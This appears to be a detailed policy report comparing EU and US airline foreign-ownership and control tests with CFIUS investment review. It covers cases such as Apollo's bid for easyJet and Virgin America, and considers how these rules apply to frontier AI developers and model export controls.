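If no other shareholder stays, the family and the trust will together hold 50.1 per cent. The plan needs both to count as European. Stelios Haji-Ioannou is a citizen of both Cyprus and Britain. The German merger notice, *Laufende Fusionskontrollverfahren* (2026), lists the family group as British, but the Commission traces ownership to individuals, so where the family's companies are based should not matter. The trustee would be a Jersey company under EU ownership and control.

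Apollo's *Alternative Offer Term Sheet* (2026), a non-binding summary published in August, also provides for weighted voting. Before each shareholders' meeting, the board would work out how many votes EU nationals controlled. If they lacked a majority, it would increase the votes on each of their shares, reduce the votes on each non-EU share, or both. For example, if other non-EU shareholders also stayed and EU nationals, including the trust, ended up with 45 per cent of the shares, giving each of their shares 1.25 votes would give them 56.25 votes for every 55 held by everyone else.

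Weighted voting gives EU nationals a majority of the votes no matter who buys the shares, but it doesn't limit the vetoes, board seats and financing that the term sheet gives Apollo.

### What happens to shareholders who stay

Shareholders who stay will swap their listed shares for shares with no public market. They must exchange their whole holding, though the company may pay part in cash if too many apply. They must also declare the nationality of the ultimate owner. With a few exceptions, they cannot sell for three years, and after that they must let any other shareholder with at least 20 per cent make an offer before they sell. The easyJet board recommended the cash offer but made no recommendation on the new shares, and its financial adviser could not judge whether the terms of those shares were fair.

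Lyon (2026), in *Easyjet shareholder rights to be watered down under Apollo deal*, reported that smaller holders were highly unlikely to receive dividends. They also get little influence, because only Apollo and the Haji-Ioannou family are likely to reach the 20 per cent threshold for appointing a director and vetoing certain decisions.

Small non-EU shareholders also bear the risk of a breach. If the company needed to restore its European majority, it could remove votes from ordinary shares, force their sale or buy them back, generally starting with the most recent shareholders. The term sheet exempts Apollo's shares from these measures, although weighted voting could still dilute Apollo's votes. A British saver with a few hundred shares might therefore have to sell while Apollo, the largest non-EU shareholder, kept its whole stake.

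### Would the plan pass the Commission's test?

Austria's licensing authority has to decide whether easyJet's EU airline still qualifies for its licence, and the European Commission can intervene. The August terms are the fullest public account of the plan, though Apollo has since changed at least the board.

The plan seems to meet the ownership requirement by a fraction of a percentage point. The preference shares should not count as equity, because they carry no vote and pay a fixed return. But if the authority refused to count the trust as European, EU ownership would fall to 45.1 per cent.

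The preference shares reduce the Europeans' share of the profits because they pay Apollo or its affiliates 14 per cent a year before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If Apollo held £500 million of them and the company had £300 million to distribute, Apollo would take £70 million first. The family and the trust would then receive 50.1 per cent of the remaining £230 million, about £115 million, or 38 per cent of the total. The Commission has indicated that one-third of the profits may be enough, so the preference shares alone should not block the plan.

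The board is harder to assess. Apollo planned nine directors:

| Directors | Who chooses them | EU nationals required |
|---|---|---|
| Four, including the chair | Apollo | Two |
| One | The Haji-Ioannou family | One |
| Two independent directors | Apollo at first, later a shareholder vote | Two |
| The chief executive and chief financial officer | They sit by virtue of their jobs | None |

Five of the nine directors would be EU nationals, but Apollo would appoint two of those five. If directors are counted by who appoints them, as the guidelines suggest, Apollo would have four reliable votes, one short of a majority, and the family would have one. The chair would have no casting vote, and tied decisions would go to the shareholders, where EU nationals have the majority.

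EU shareholders could also fill vacant board seats and remove directors not appointed by Apollo or the family. But apart from Apollo, only shareholders who together held at least 47.5 per cent could nominate candidates. The family, with 45.1 per cent, would need the trust or other shareholders to join it in nominating anyone.

Apollo's vetoes are probably the weakest part of the plan. Some protect its investment in ways the Commission accepts, such as those over new share issues and winding up the company. Others affect how the airline is run. Apollo could block any material change in strategy or business activities, and any capital spending above £200 million outside the agreed business plan and budget, such as a large aircraft order. The family would have vetoes too, including over acquisitions above £500 million, but the guidelines do not count a power to block as control.

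In Apollo's favour, the August terms gave it no direct veto over the choice of chief executive or the annual budget. Swissair had a veto over Sabena's chief executive and still passed, although that ruling is a weak precedent. The two executives on easyJet's board would also work for a company in which Apollo is likely to be the largest shareholder.

Financing gives Apollo further influence. It would hold nearly half the ordinary shares and, with its affiliates, the preference shares, so it would supply more of the shareholders' capital than its ordinary stake suggests. If the company stopped paying the preference dividend in cash, the unpaid amount would grow at 15 per cent a year. The company could redeem the preference shares early only if their holders had received at least one and a half times their investment. No shareholder has to provide more money, but if the airline ran short, Apollo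 would be the obvious investor to ask. Air Berlin and Alitalia depended on Etihad for money in the same way.

Commercial ties look less troubling because the family could veto any deal between easyJet and Apollo's affiliates. Apollo owns two aircraft-finance businesses that could supply or fund easyJet's planes.

Apollo would have the most power over a sale of the airline. For the first three years, every shareholder with at least 20 per cent would have to agree to a sale or a stock market listing. After that, Apollo could start either on its own, and the board would have to carry it out. The family could bid for the airline during the following three years, but Apollo would not have to accept. The EU shareholders could not start a sale without Apollo's consent, even if they held a majority of the votes. Any buyer would still have to satisfy the nationality rule.

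Apollo has prepared for objections. If a regulator finds that the structure breaks the rule, Apollo and the remaining shareholders must amend it, keeping as close to the original terms as they can. Apollo can therefore start with strong rights and give up only what the authorities insist on.

### The planned revision of the EU rule

The bids prompted a response in Brussels. On 22 July Reuters reported that the EU was preparing to revise its airline ownership rules to stop foreign investors from gaining effective control. An EU official confirmed the plan, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Η ΕΕ αναθεωρεί κανόνες ιδιοκτησίας αερογραμμών από ξένους ενόψει εξαγοράς EasyJet* (2026). *EU will Beteiligungsregeln für Airlinesektor straffen* (2026), an article on the German site aero.de, explained that the aim is to prevent non-EU buyers from getting round the rules by using a European partner as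 a front. The revision was due to begin in the autumn. easyJet's shares fell by as much as 12 per cent on 22 July.

Mid-November accounts of the takeover still described the existing test. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to any change to Regulation 1008/2008, which usually takes more than a year. A new law is therefore unlikely to be in force when Apollo hopes to complete its purchase, though it could apply to easyJet afterwards. The Commission can rewrite its guidelines faster because they need no vote, but guidelines cannot change what the Regulation means.

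A stricter test of control would disappoint the many airlines that complained in the Commission's 2019 evaluation about their access to foreign capital. easyJet's management supports the takeover. Its chief executive, Kenton Jarvis, said after the vote that Apollo backed the airline's existing strategy.

Most investors have taken the cash and left the regulatory risk to Apollo. Their near-unanimous vote is weak evidence of whether the structure is lawful, because a shareholder who sells for £7.15 a share is unaffected if the airline later loses its licence.

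easyJet's employees have a stake in the deal. The airline's European Works Council, which represents staff in several countries, argued that the deal's structure threatened easyJet's long-term resilience, and objected that the commitments on jobs were non-binding and lasted only 12 months. Staff bodies in France, Portugal and Spain withheld their endorsement, while those in Britain and Germany took no position on the financial terms. In the 2019 evaluation, trade unions warned that an owner could divert passengers to its own hub, but Apollo has no hub. The works council's objections concern debt and job security, which a nationality test does not address.

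## United States airlines: the 25 per cent voting cap and actual control

Apollo, an American firm, hopes to hold up to 49.9 per cent of the ordinary shares in easyJet's new parent company. A European investor could not hold that many votes in an American airline. American officials may also reject an airline for a degree of foreign influence that the European Commission would accept.

### The four conditions

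Only a "citizen of the United States" may hold the certificate that an American airline needs to operate. The U.S. Code (2010) defines the phrase in section 40102(a)(15) of Title 49. To qualify, a company must be organised under American law, and its president and at least two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers must be US citizens. US citizens must own or control at least 75 per cent of the votes, and the company must be under their "actual control". A partnership qualifies only if every partner is an individual US citizen.

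Officials can check the first three conditions against passports and a share register. The fourth came from a regulator, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2006). The original statute covered only directors, officers and votes, but the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines until the end of 1984, also required Americans to control the airline in practice. The Department took over the Board's work and kept the requirement. In December 2003 Congress added "actual control" to the statute, which settled any doubt about the Department's power to require it but left the Department to define the term.

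The U.S. Department of Transportation tests whether a foreigner would have "a substantial ability to influence the carrier's activities", a phrase that its *Order Declining Review* (2004) took from a 1989 decision on Northwest Airlines. As in Europe, the mere possibility of influence can be enough. But the EU rule concerns decisive influence, a higher threshold than substantial influence, so an investor could pass the European test and fail the American one.

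The statute does not limit foreign ownership of non-voting shares, but the Department allows foreigners no more than 49 per cent of an airline's total equity. This ceiling comes from the Department's practice and is not in the statutory definition, although Travel Weekly's *DOT ruling says Virgin America is a faux American* described it as US law. An airline with 680 voting shares and 320 non-voting shares could sell foreigners all the non-voting shares and 170 of the voting ones, giving them 49 per cent of the equity and 25 per cent of the votes.

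### KLM and Northwest

Almost all of KLM's 57 per cent stake in Northwest was non-voting, so the 1989 investment met every numerical limit in the statute. KLM could nominate only one of Northwest's twelve directors, according to Buissing. It could also advise on financial matters through a special committee. The Department worried that the ties between the two airlines would give KLM more influence than its votes suggested.

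Besides the voting trust, the Department insisted on limits to foreign holdings, and KLM reduced its shareholding and turned it into a loan. By 1991 the limits were 49 per cent of Northwest's equity and 25 per cent of its votes. The Department eventually concluded that Americans firmly controlled the airline. Turning shares into debt may have left KLM with about as much money at stake, but KLM gave up a claim on future profits.

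Officials were more relaxed about commercial ties. Northwest and KLM applied for antitrust immunity in September 1992 and received final approval in January 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's record of airline alliances. The immunity let them integrate their services and operate as if they were a single airline. The Department found that this would not put Northwest under KLM's control. An American airline could therefore plan its business jointly with a foreign one if the foreign airline's investment stayed within the limits.

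### Discovery Airways

Discovery Airways, a new carrier in Hawaii, had less success in 1990. Its chairman, Phillip Ho, owned 75 per cent of the stock but also headed Nansay Hawaii, part of a Japanese property business that had promised the airline up to $12 million in loans. An Italian executive held another 15 per cent, and British Aerospace, which supplied the aircraft, contributed $2.5 million.

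Rival airlines and their unions objected. The Department gave Discovery a provisional nine-month certificate so that it could prove Americans controlled it, and flights began in March. Ho refused to appear before the Department without a subpoena. In July the Department ordered the airline to stop flying within a week. Ho then tried to sell the stake, but officials considered this insufficient because much of the start-up money was Japanese and a sale would not change that.

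### DHL Airways and its only large customer

DHL Airways depended on a foreign customer, the DHL network, for which it flew parcels within the United States. The network belonged to Deutsche Post, Germany's partly privatised postal company, and could not fly those routes itself because only American airlines may carry domestic traffic. In 2001 William Robinson, a US citizen, acquired 75 per cent of the airline's votes and a DHL company took the other 25 per cent, the most that the statute allows a foreign owner.

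FedEx and UPS, which together had about 80 per cent of the US parcel and express market, disputed the airline's citizenship. The Department's staff reviewed the airline informally and cleared it in May 2002. The two companies petitioned for a public inquiry, and in 2003 Congress ordered a formal hearing before an administrative law judge.

Before the hearing began, the owners sold the airline for $60 million to three investors led by John Dasburg, a former chief executive of Northwest. The buyers renamed it Astar Air Cargo. Americans now owned all the shares, but Astar still reserved 38 of its 39 aircraft for DHL, which had to pay at least $15 million a year whether or not it used the flights. Boeing's finance arm lent $50 million of the purchase price, and Deutsche Post supported the loan by guaranteeing that DHL would honour the contract.

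The judge held 14 days of hearings and found that Astar was American. Astar set its own budget, hired its own staff and chose its own fleet. The judge thought the contract protected Astar, because DHL had to use Astar's flights and would owe substantial compensation if it defaulted. The Department of Transportation let the decision stand in May 2004. The department had never held that a foreign company controlled an airline merely by providing most of its revenue. It also looked for other links, such as a large shareholding, loans or shared managers.

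Congress had adopted a stricter test for military work. A 2003 law barred the Defense Department from paying for certain air transport if the airline had earned at least half its operating revenue over three years from one foreign source, and that source either owned voting shares in the airline or belonged to a foreign state. Astar satisfied the Department of Transportation but failed this test because of Deutsche Post. A frontier AI developer that earned most of its revenue from one state-owned foreign customer could likewise comply with a cap on foreign votes but fail a revenue test.

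### The attempt to relax the test

The DHL dispute drew attention to how the Department judged control. In March 2003 its Inspector General identified seven factors that recurred in past decisions but were not listed together in any public document, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2005). The factors were disproportionate voting rights, vetoes, buy-out clauses, equity, significant contracts, debt, and family or business relationships. Six carriers, including American, Delta and UPS, opposed writing the list into regulations. United argued that a fixed list could dictate how airlines arranged their investment and management. The Department instead put a list on its website and said it was not exhaustive.

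In November 2005 the Department went further and proposed narrowing the meaning of actual control. The change would have applied only to investors from countries that gave Americans comparable rights to invest in their airlines and had an open-skies agreement with the United States, which removes most limits on routes between the two countries. US citizens would have had to control an airline's organisational documents, safety, security and participation in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. They could have delegated commercial decisions, such as which routes to fly, to a foreign minority investor. The 75 per cent voting rule and the quotas for directors and officers would have stayed.

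The Department argued that foreign investors often wanted an active role in the airline, or safeguards for their money, and that refusing both had effectively closed the global capital market to American carriers. Delta, United and FedEx agreed. Continental, Alaska and US Airways opposed the change, as did unions representing pilots, flight attendants and mechanics. The opponents said Congress had meant in 2003 to preserve the traditional meaning of actual control, and they predicted harm to safety, the reserve fleet and airline workers. The Department answered that Congress had not defined the term or told the Department to follow its own past interpretations.

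In May 2006 the Department of Transportation published a revised proposal. It would have required that American owners be able to take back any power they delegated, and it would have reserved for them all safety and security decisions and all airlift commitments to the military. The Department said that publishing a revision would also let members of Congress, who had taken a strong interest, review the proposal again. It withdrew the proposal later that year. Resistance in Congress was probably the main reason, because Congress could have overridden the rule.

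### Why Virgin America failed at first

Virgin America applied for a certificate in December 2005, while the relaxed test was still under discussion. The relaxation would probably not have helped it, because the United States had no open-skies agreement with the United Kingdom.

Richard Branson's Virgin Group, a British conglomerate, created Virgin America in 2004 under the name Best Air. It wrote the business plan, hired the managers, ordered Airbus aircraft and then looked for American investors. In November 2005 VAI Partners, an American investment company funded mainly by hedge funds, took 75 per cent of the votes and the right to appoint six of the nine voting directors. A Virgin company and two British executives held the remaining votes. One executive, Frances Farrow, held 100 shares but 13.6 per cent of the votes, because each of her shares carried about 1,545 votes.

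The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006), issued on 27 December, proposed to refuse the application on the grounds that VAI was not American and that Virgin Group controlled the airline.

VAI failed because the Department normally tests each layer of ownership in turn and treats a partnership with even one foreign partner as wholly foreign. VAI's largest owner, Black Canyon, was an American company. Another American company owned 99.9 per cent of Black Canyon, and an investment partnership owned 98 per cent of that second company. The partnership had some foreign partners, so the Department regarded the whole chain as foreign. The other large investors were two Cyrus group companies owned almost entirely by Cayman Islands funds. Because most of VAI's owners were classed as foreign, the Department also counted VAI and its 75 per cent of the votes as foreign.

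The Department sometimes uses a more lenient method, multiplying the percentages at each layer of ownership to find the foreign investors' ultimate share, as it had recently done for Hawaiian Airlines. It reserves this method for cases in which the foreign investors are passive and none has more than a very small interest. Virgin Group's role in the airline ruled it out.

The Department based its actual-control finding on several ties to Virgin Group. Branson had appointed the chief executive, Fred Reid, more than a year before the American investors arrived. Reid was a US citizen, as the statute required, but the Department still counted his appointment as a sign of Virgin's influence. The airline had also taken over aircraft leases almost identical to those Virgin had negotiated.

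Virgin's financing mattered more. American and Delta pointed out that Virgin Group had lent about $131.9 million, while VAI had invested $10 million. VAI's investors also held options to sell their shares to Virgin in certain circumstances. The European Commission worries about such put options when foreigners hold them, but here the American investors held them, which raised the suspicion that Virgin was bearing the investors' ownership risks. The Department thought this suggested that Virgin had brought in the investors to create "an impression of U.S. citizenship".

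The Department placed the brand licence "at the very heart" of the case. An American airline may license a foreign brand, but it must keep its independence and be able to exist without the brand. Virgin America's business plan depended entirely on the Virgin name, and the licence restricted the airline's commercial decisions. Virgin Group could also block particular decisions by the airline, its board and VAI, a power the Department called impermissible "negative control".

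Much of this came from the airline's competitors. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways opposed the application, along with the pilots' union. Their motives were commercial, but their outside lawyers and experts could read the confidential agreements and found weaknesses that an informal review might have missed.

### The changes that won approval

Virgin America submitted a revised plan in January 2007, and the Department tentatively approved it in March. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007) accepted the airline's changes and added several of its own:

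| Concern | Change |
|---|---|
| Foreign money in the hedge funds | Foreign investors excluded from any share in Virgin America |
| Virgin Group's votes | A voting trust, with a trustee whom the American directors must approve |
| The board | Two Virgin directors instead of three, and none on the pay committee |
| The chief executive | A replacement with no previous link to Virgin |
| Loan terms and contracts | Virgin gives up its vetoes over dividends, new senior debt, major contracts and fundamental changes to the business |
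| The brand licence | Freedom to fly without the Virgin name, and no royalties on those flights |

The voting trust was unusual because Virgin Group held no more than 25 per cent of the votes and did not need a trust to meet the cap. The Department wanted the trust to neutralise the influence that came with a lawful stake. The trustee could vote in Virgin's interest on ordinary matters, but had to vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders if the American investors' directors found a potential conflict of interest, for instance over the brand licence.

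The Department left some ties in place. Like the Commission, it would not count Virgin's warrants to buy more shares unless Virgin exercised them. It let the American investors keep their put options because the options reduced their risk without removing it.

By January 2007 Virgin's loans had reached about $230 million. The Department decided that a debt of this size did not by itself give Virgin control once it had given up its vetoes, but required Virgin America to report any further loan from the group in advance. The decision on control is open to doubt because the Department had found the previous December that the airline's survival depended on Virgin's money. An airline that may need another loan has good reason to listen to its lender, even if the lender has no veto.

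A new $10 million investment by the hedge funds also gave Virgin Group some leverage over them. Virgin America could buy back these shares after 180 days, at a price that rose over time. Delta calculated that the investors would receive nearly $15 million after six months and $30 million after two years. Only directors without an interest in the shares could approve the purchase, which in practice meant Virgin Group's two directors. US Airways warned that Virgin Group could offer an earlier or later purchase in return for concessions elsewhere. The Department agreed that the competitors had described the terms correctly, but required the airline only to report any decision to buy.

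Virgin America accepted all the conditions except Reid's removal. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (2007), issued in May, gave the airline six months to replace Reid and let him consult for up to three more months. The flight attendants' union objected that the airline would not exist without Virgin's support. The Department agreed that Virgin had provided the impetus and the start-up finance but considered that the changes had removed Virgin's ability to control the airline.

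A later review suggests that the dependence lasted longer. In January 2010 the Department found that the airline was still American, according to CAPA's *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds* (2010). Business Travel News' *DOT affirmed Virgin America's eligibility to operate domestic U.S. service* reported that Virgin America had agreed to more changes and had promised to find new capital outside Virgin Group.

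### How the American and European tests differ

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign votes | Up to 25% | Less than 50% |
| Foreign equity | Up to 49%, by administrative practice | Less than 50%, excluding capital that gives no real say or share of profits |
| Managers | President and two-thirds of directors and managing officers must be citizens | No nationality quota |
| Influence | Foreigners must not have substantial influence | EU nationals must have decisive influence |

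Under American rules, Swissair's stake in Sabena and Apollo's planned stake in easyJet would both exceed the voting cap before officials considered who controlled the airlines.

The EU is also more lenient about capital. Apollo's preference shares in easyJet probably do not count as equity under EU rules. In the United States, KLM had to cut a stake that consisted almost entirely of non-voting shares. But American officials have allowed foreign investors to replace equity with debt, and both KLM and Virgin used loans to keep more money in an airline than the equity limit permitted.

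The Commission and the Department differ most clearly on vetoes. The Commission accepts some foreign vetoes as ordinary protection for an investment. The Department regards even standard loan terms as a possible source of control, and it made Virgin give up vetoes that a commercial lender would commonly expect. A foreign investor in an American airline must therefore accept more risk with less protection, as the Department itself complained about the test in 2005.

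Both systems leave the final decision to officials who weigh all the circumstances, so investors cannot be sure in advance that a structure will pass. Virgin America waited 17 months for its certificate, and its hedge fund investors had designed their investment around the more lenient method used for Hawaiian Airlines. The Department publishes its reasoning in contested applications, which the Commission has rarely done. But the public versions of the Virgin America orders omit the confidential terms of the loans and much of the brand licence. Another airline could therefore learn which ties concerned the Department, but not exactly how much of each it would allow.

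## CFIUS: reviewing each deal, with no fixed limit

Unlike airlines, most American companies face no cap on foreign ownership. A foreign buyer may acquire 5 per cent or all of a chipmaker unless the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) finds that the purchase threatens national security. The same applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, so CFIUS review is the closest thing American AI developers now have to a foreign-ownership rule.

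### Who decides, and how a case proceeds

The Treasury Department chairs the committee. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, the other permanent members are the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Agriculture Department joins for deals involving farmland or food production. The committee's trade and defence officials do not always agree.

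CFIUS may consider only national security. The Treasury Department declined to define "national security" when it rewrote the committee's regulations in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). It pointed instead to factors listed in the statute, such as defence production needs and American leadership in technology, and to Congress's view that the committee should not weigh "issues of national interest absent a national security nexus".

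Most filings are voluntary. The parties can submit a declaration, a short form that the committee must answer within 30 days. The committee may clear the deal, ask for a full filing, open a review itself or reply that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. The full filing, called a notice, starts a review of up to 45 days. The committee can add an investigation of another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. If it finds a risk that no conditions can remove, it may refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can prohibit a purchase or order the buyer to sell.

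These deadlines add up to 120 days, but many cases take longer. When time runs short, the parties can ask to withdraw their notice and refile it, which resets the deadlines.

A cleared deal gets a "safe harbour", which means that neither the committee nor the president will reopen it unless the parties misled officials or broke their conditions. A buyer that does not file lacks this protection, and CFIUS can review a deal years after it has closed, as it did with the purchase behind TikTok. In 2020 the Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video-display equipment. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell it, and the Justice Department sued when the company failed to do so. A federal court has since rejected the parent group's due process claims and granted a preliminary injunction, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). The law firm advises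 clients that their practical remedy is to negotiate with the committee, because courts tend to defer to the government on national security. In 2014 an appeals court held that a blocked buyer must be able to see the unclassified evidence, but the statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings.

### The power to decide important matters

CFIUS has always been able to review deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to decide "important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the holder uses it. The power can come from votes, board seats, a special share, contracts, informal arrangements or any other means.

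The matters emphasized in the regulation include selling the main assets, closing or moving factories and laboratories, approving the budget, entering new lines of business, ending significant contracts, and appointing senior managers. The list also includes two matters that would be particularly important to a technology company, the rules for handling its confidential technical information and the hiring or dismissal of staff with access to sensitive technology.

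Some protections for minority investors do not amount to control. An investor may block the sale of substantially all the company's assets or a voluntary bankruptcy, stop the company from contracting with its majority owners, and buy more shares to avoid dilution. CFIUS judges any other protection case by case. The regulations work through several examples, including one on a promise not to vote that appears in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301 Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a reprint of the neighbouring rules:

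| Foreign holding | Rights that come with it | Can CFIUS review it as control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | May terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven directors and the standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | A binding promise of passivity, plus two standard protections | No |
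| 50%, split equally among five unrelated investors | Votes, with no arrangement to act together | No |
| 50%, held by one investor | A promise not to use its votes for ten years | Yes |

Unlike the European Commission, CFIUS can treat a power to block decisions as control, so a single veto can matter more than owning a fifth of the shares. Apollo's planned vetoes at easyJet would probably meet the American definition whatever the size of its stake.

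During the 2020 revision, investors' representatives complained that the threshold was too low and discouraged investment. Treasury replied that Congress had given no instruction to narrow it. The complaint is weaker here than it would be in aviation, because an airline under foreign control loses its licence, whereas a finding of control at CFIUS only allows the committee to review the deal. A low threshold is workable if the regulator approves most of the deals that cross it.

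As the example with five investors shows, foreigners may together own half or more of an American company without anyone having control, as long as they are unrelated and do not coordinate. CFIUS's test does not cover this case because it considers what each investor can do. An airline-style cap limits the total foreign share, so it would catch a company owned mostly by unrelated foreigners.

### Passive stakes and covered investments

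A foreign investor with 10 per cent of the votes or less is exempt from the control rules if it holds the stake solely for passive investment. An investor that buys 7 per cent on the stock market and does nothing more is exempt, but one that buys 5 per cent with the right to appoint one of eleven directors is not, although a single seat may still fall short of control.

Until 2018 the committee generally could not review a stake like that, with a board seat but no control. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act then extended its jurisdiction to some minority holdings, known as covered investments. These must be in what the regulations call TID businesses, which deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Cooley's *CFIUS Final Rule Leverages Export Control Principles* (2020) called the change a dramatic departure from the committee's old jurisdiction.

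A minority stake in a TID business becomes a covered investment if it gives the foreigner any one of these rights, which FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* sets out:

- access to the company's material technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, the right to observe its meetings, or the right to nominate a director
- a say, other than by voting shares, in important decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or personal data

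The rule on covered investments sets no minimum percentage. A foreigner who holds 4 per cent of a critical-technology company and has an observer in the boardroom has made a covered investment, but one who holds 7 per cent with no special rights has not. The rule is meant to stop secrets leaking through small holdings, which share caps miss. Licensed airlines are exempt, presumably because the Department of Transportation already checks who influences them.

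Foreigners often invest through funds as limited partners, who supply money while a general partner makes the decisions. A foreign limited partner may sit on a fund's advisory committee without triggering a review if the fund meets the conditions in eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*. The main ones are that a general partner who is not foreign runs the fund and that the limited partner cannot control the fund's decisions or see the target's technical information. If a limited partner does receive that information, CFIUS treats the partner's indirect holding as a covered investment.

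Investors from certain allied states, called "excepted" states, are exempt from review of covered investments. By 2022 Treasury had named Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The investor must also meet conditions on where it is based and who owns it, so a Chinese-owned company registered in London would not qualify. The exemption does not cover deals that give the investor control, so a British company that wants to buy an American one outright faces the same review as any other foreign buyer.

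Under eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, parties must file at least 30 days before completion in two situations. The first is when a foreign investor acquires 25 per cent or more of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state (other than an excepted one) holds 49 per cent or more of the votes in that investor. The second is when a foreign investor would gain control of, or covered rights in, an American company making a critical technology that the company would need a licence to export to the investor, or to anyone with 25 per cent or more of the votes in the investor. Failure to file can bring a fine as large as the value of the deal. Investors treated 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 as mandatory.

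### What would bring an AI developer under the stricter rules

CFIUS can review any deal that might give a foreigner control of an American AI developer, whatever the developer makes. Whether it can review a smaller stake depends on whether the developer is a TID business. The hardest part of that question is whether the developer's models are a critical technology.

The term "critical technologies" covers only technology that other laws already control. eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* refers to lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dangerous pathogens, to "emerging and foundational" technologies controlled under a 2018 export law, and to the Commerce Control List, the main US list of civilian goods with military uses. An item on the Commerce list counts only if the government controls it for specified reasons, including regional stability.

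In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department added the most powerful AI models to that list. Its AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models, which are the learned numbers that make a model work and that its developer keeps private. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explained that the entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for every destination, with some exceptions. The department placed the control under regional stability, as Hogan Lovells noted, so a developer of such a model would have made a critical technology.

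The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and stopped enforcing it. The department sent a replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the old rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in summer 2026, and that the department planned to remove it formally by the end of September.

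On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to comply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

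The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter adds nothing to the Commerce Control List. Rep. Liccardo's office, in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), understood the order to rest on powers over emerging and foundational technologies, which might have brought the models within the definition of critical technology by another route. Now that the order is gone, that argument has lost most of its practical importance.

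On the text as it stood in mid-2026, a closed frontier model trained above the threshold was a critical technology, because the definition covers any item on the list, whether or not the control is enforced. The government's conduct points the other way. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the Anthropic order, he said that exporting the two models no longer required a licence, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Just Security described the models as free of export controls before June, which could not be right if the department regarded 4E091 as in force. A cautious investor would file anyway, since the declaration has no fee and takes a month, while the penalty for a wrong guess could equal the whole investment. Once the department formally deletes the entry, the textual argument for compulsory filing will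 disappear, unless a new control replaces it.

A developer may be a TID business even if its models are not controlled. The regulations treat data on health, finances or location, among other categories, as sensitive when a company holds identifiable records on more than a million people. A chatbot provider that stores its users' medical questions could well meet that test. A foreign investment in the provider that came with a board seat would then be a covered investment, but filing would usually be voluntary unless the investor was backed by a foreign state and took a stake of 25 per cent or more.

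The mandatory filing rules use the technology's status on the date when the parties first commit themselves, typically by signing a binding agreement. If the government begins controlling a developer's models a month after an investor signs, that change does not require the investor to file. A developer that raises money every few months could therefore have foreign shareholders who joined under different rules.

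The Trump administration said in a strategy published on 17 August 2026 that it would work with Congress to widen CFIUS's jurisdiction over critical technology, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). Congress could name AI models in the CFIUS statute, so that a developer's status no longer changed with every revision of the export lists.

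### An American buyer with Chinese money

In November 2016, Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, a private equity firm in Palo Alto, California, agreed to buy Lattice Semiconductor for about $1.3 billion. Lattice is an Oregon company that makes chips customers can reprogram after manufacture. Canyon Bridge's money came from a fund that Chinese state companies owned.

The CFIUS regulations treat a company as a foreign person if a foreigner can control it, so they covered Canyon Bridge's bid for Lattice despite the buyer's American address. A rule based on where a company is registered would have treated the bid as a domestic purchase. The two companies filed three times to try to reach terms with the committee. Lattice said they had offered extensive conditions, but the committee recommended against the deal. The companies took it to President Trump, who prohibited it on 13 September 2017.

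The White House gave four reasons for blocking Canyon Bridge's purchase of Lattice: the possible transfer of Lattice's intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the deal, the importance of a secure chip supply, and the US government's use of Lattice products. Two of these concern the company itself and would have applied to any untrusted buyer. Canyon Bridge would have owned Lattice outright and had access to every design, so limits on its votes or board seats could not have addressed those concerns.

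Trump used the same approach in January 2026 against HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by Chinese citizens. He ordered it to give up the chip-making assets it had bought in 2024 from EMCORE, a New Jersey company.

### Nippon Steel, US Steel and the golden share

Nippon Steel of Japan, a close American ally, agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion including debt. The union representing US Steel's workers opposed the sale, as did both main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. CFIUS members could not agree on whether conditions on the deal would remove the national security risk, so they passed the decision to President Biden, who blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025. Biden argued that national security required a large domestically owned steel producer. The companies sued, claiming that politics had decided the case.

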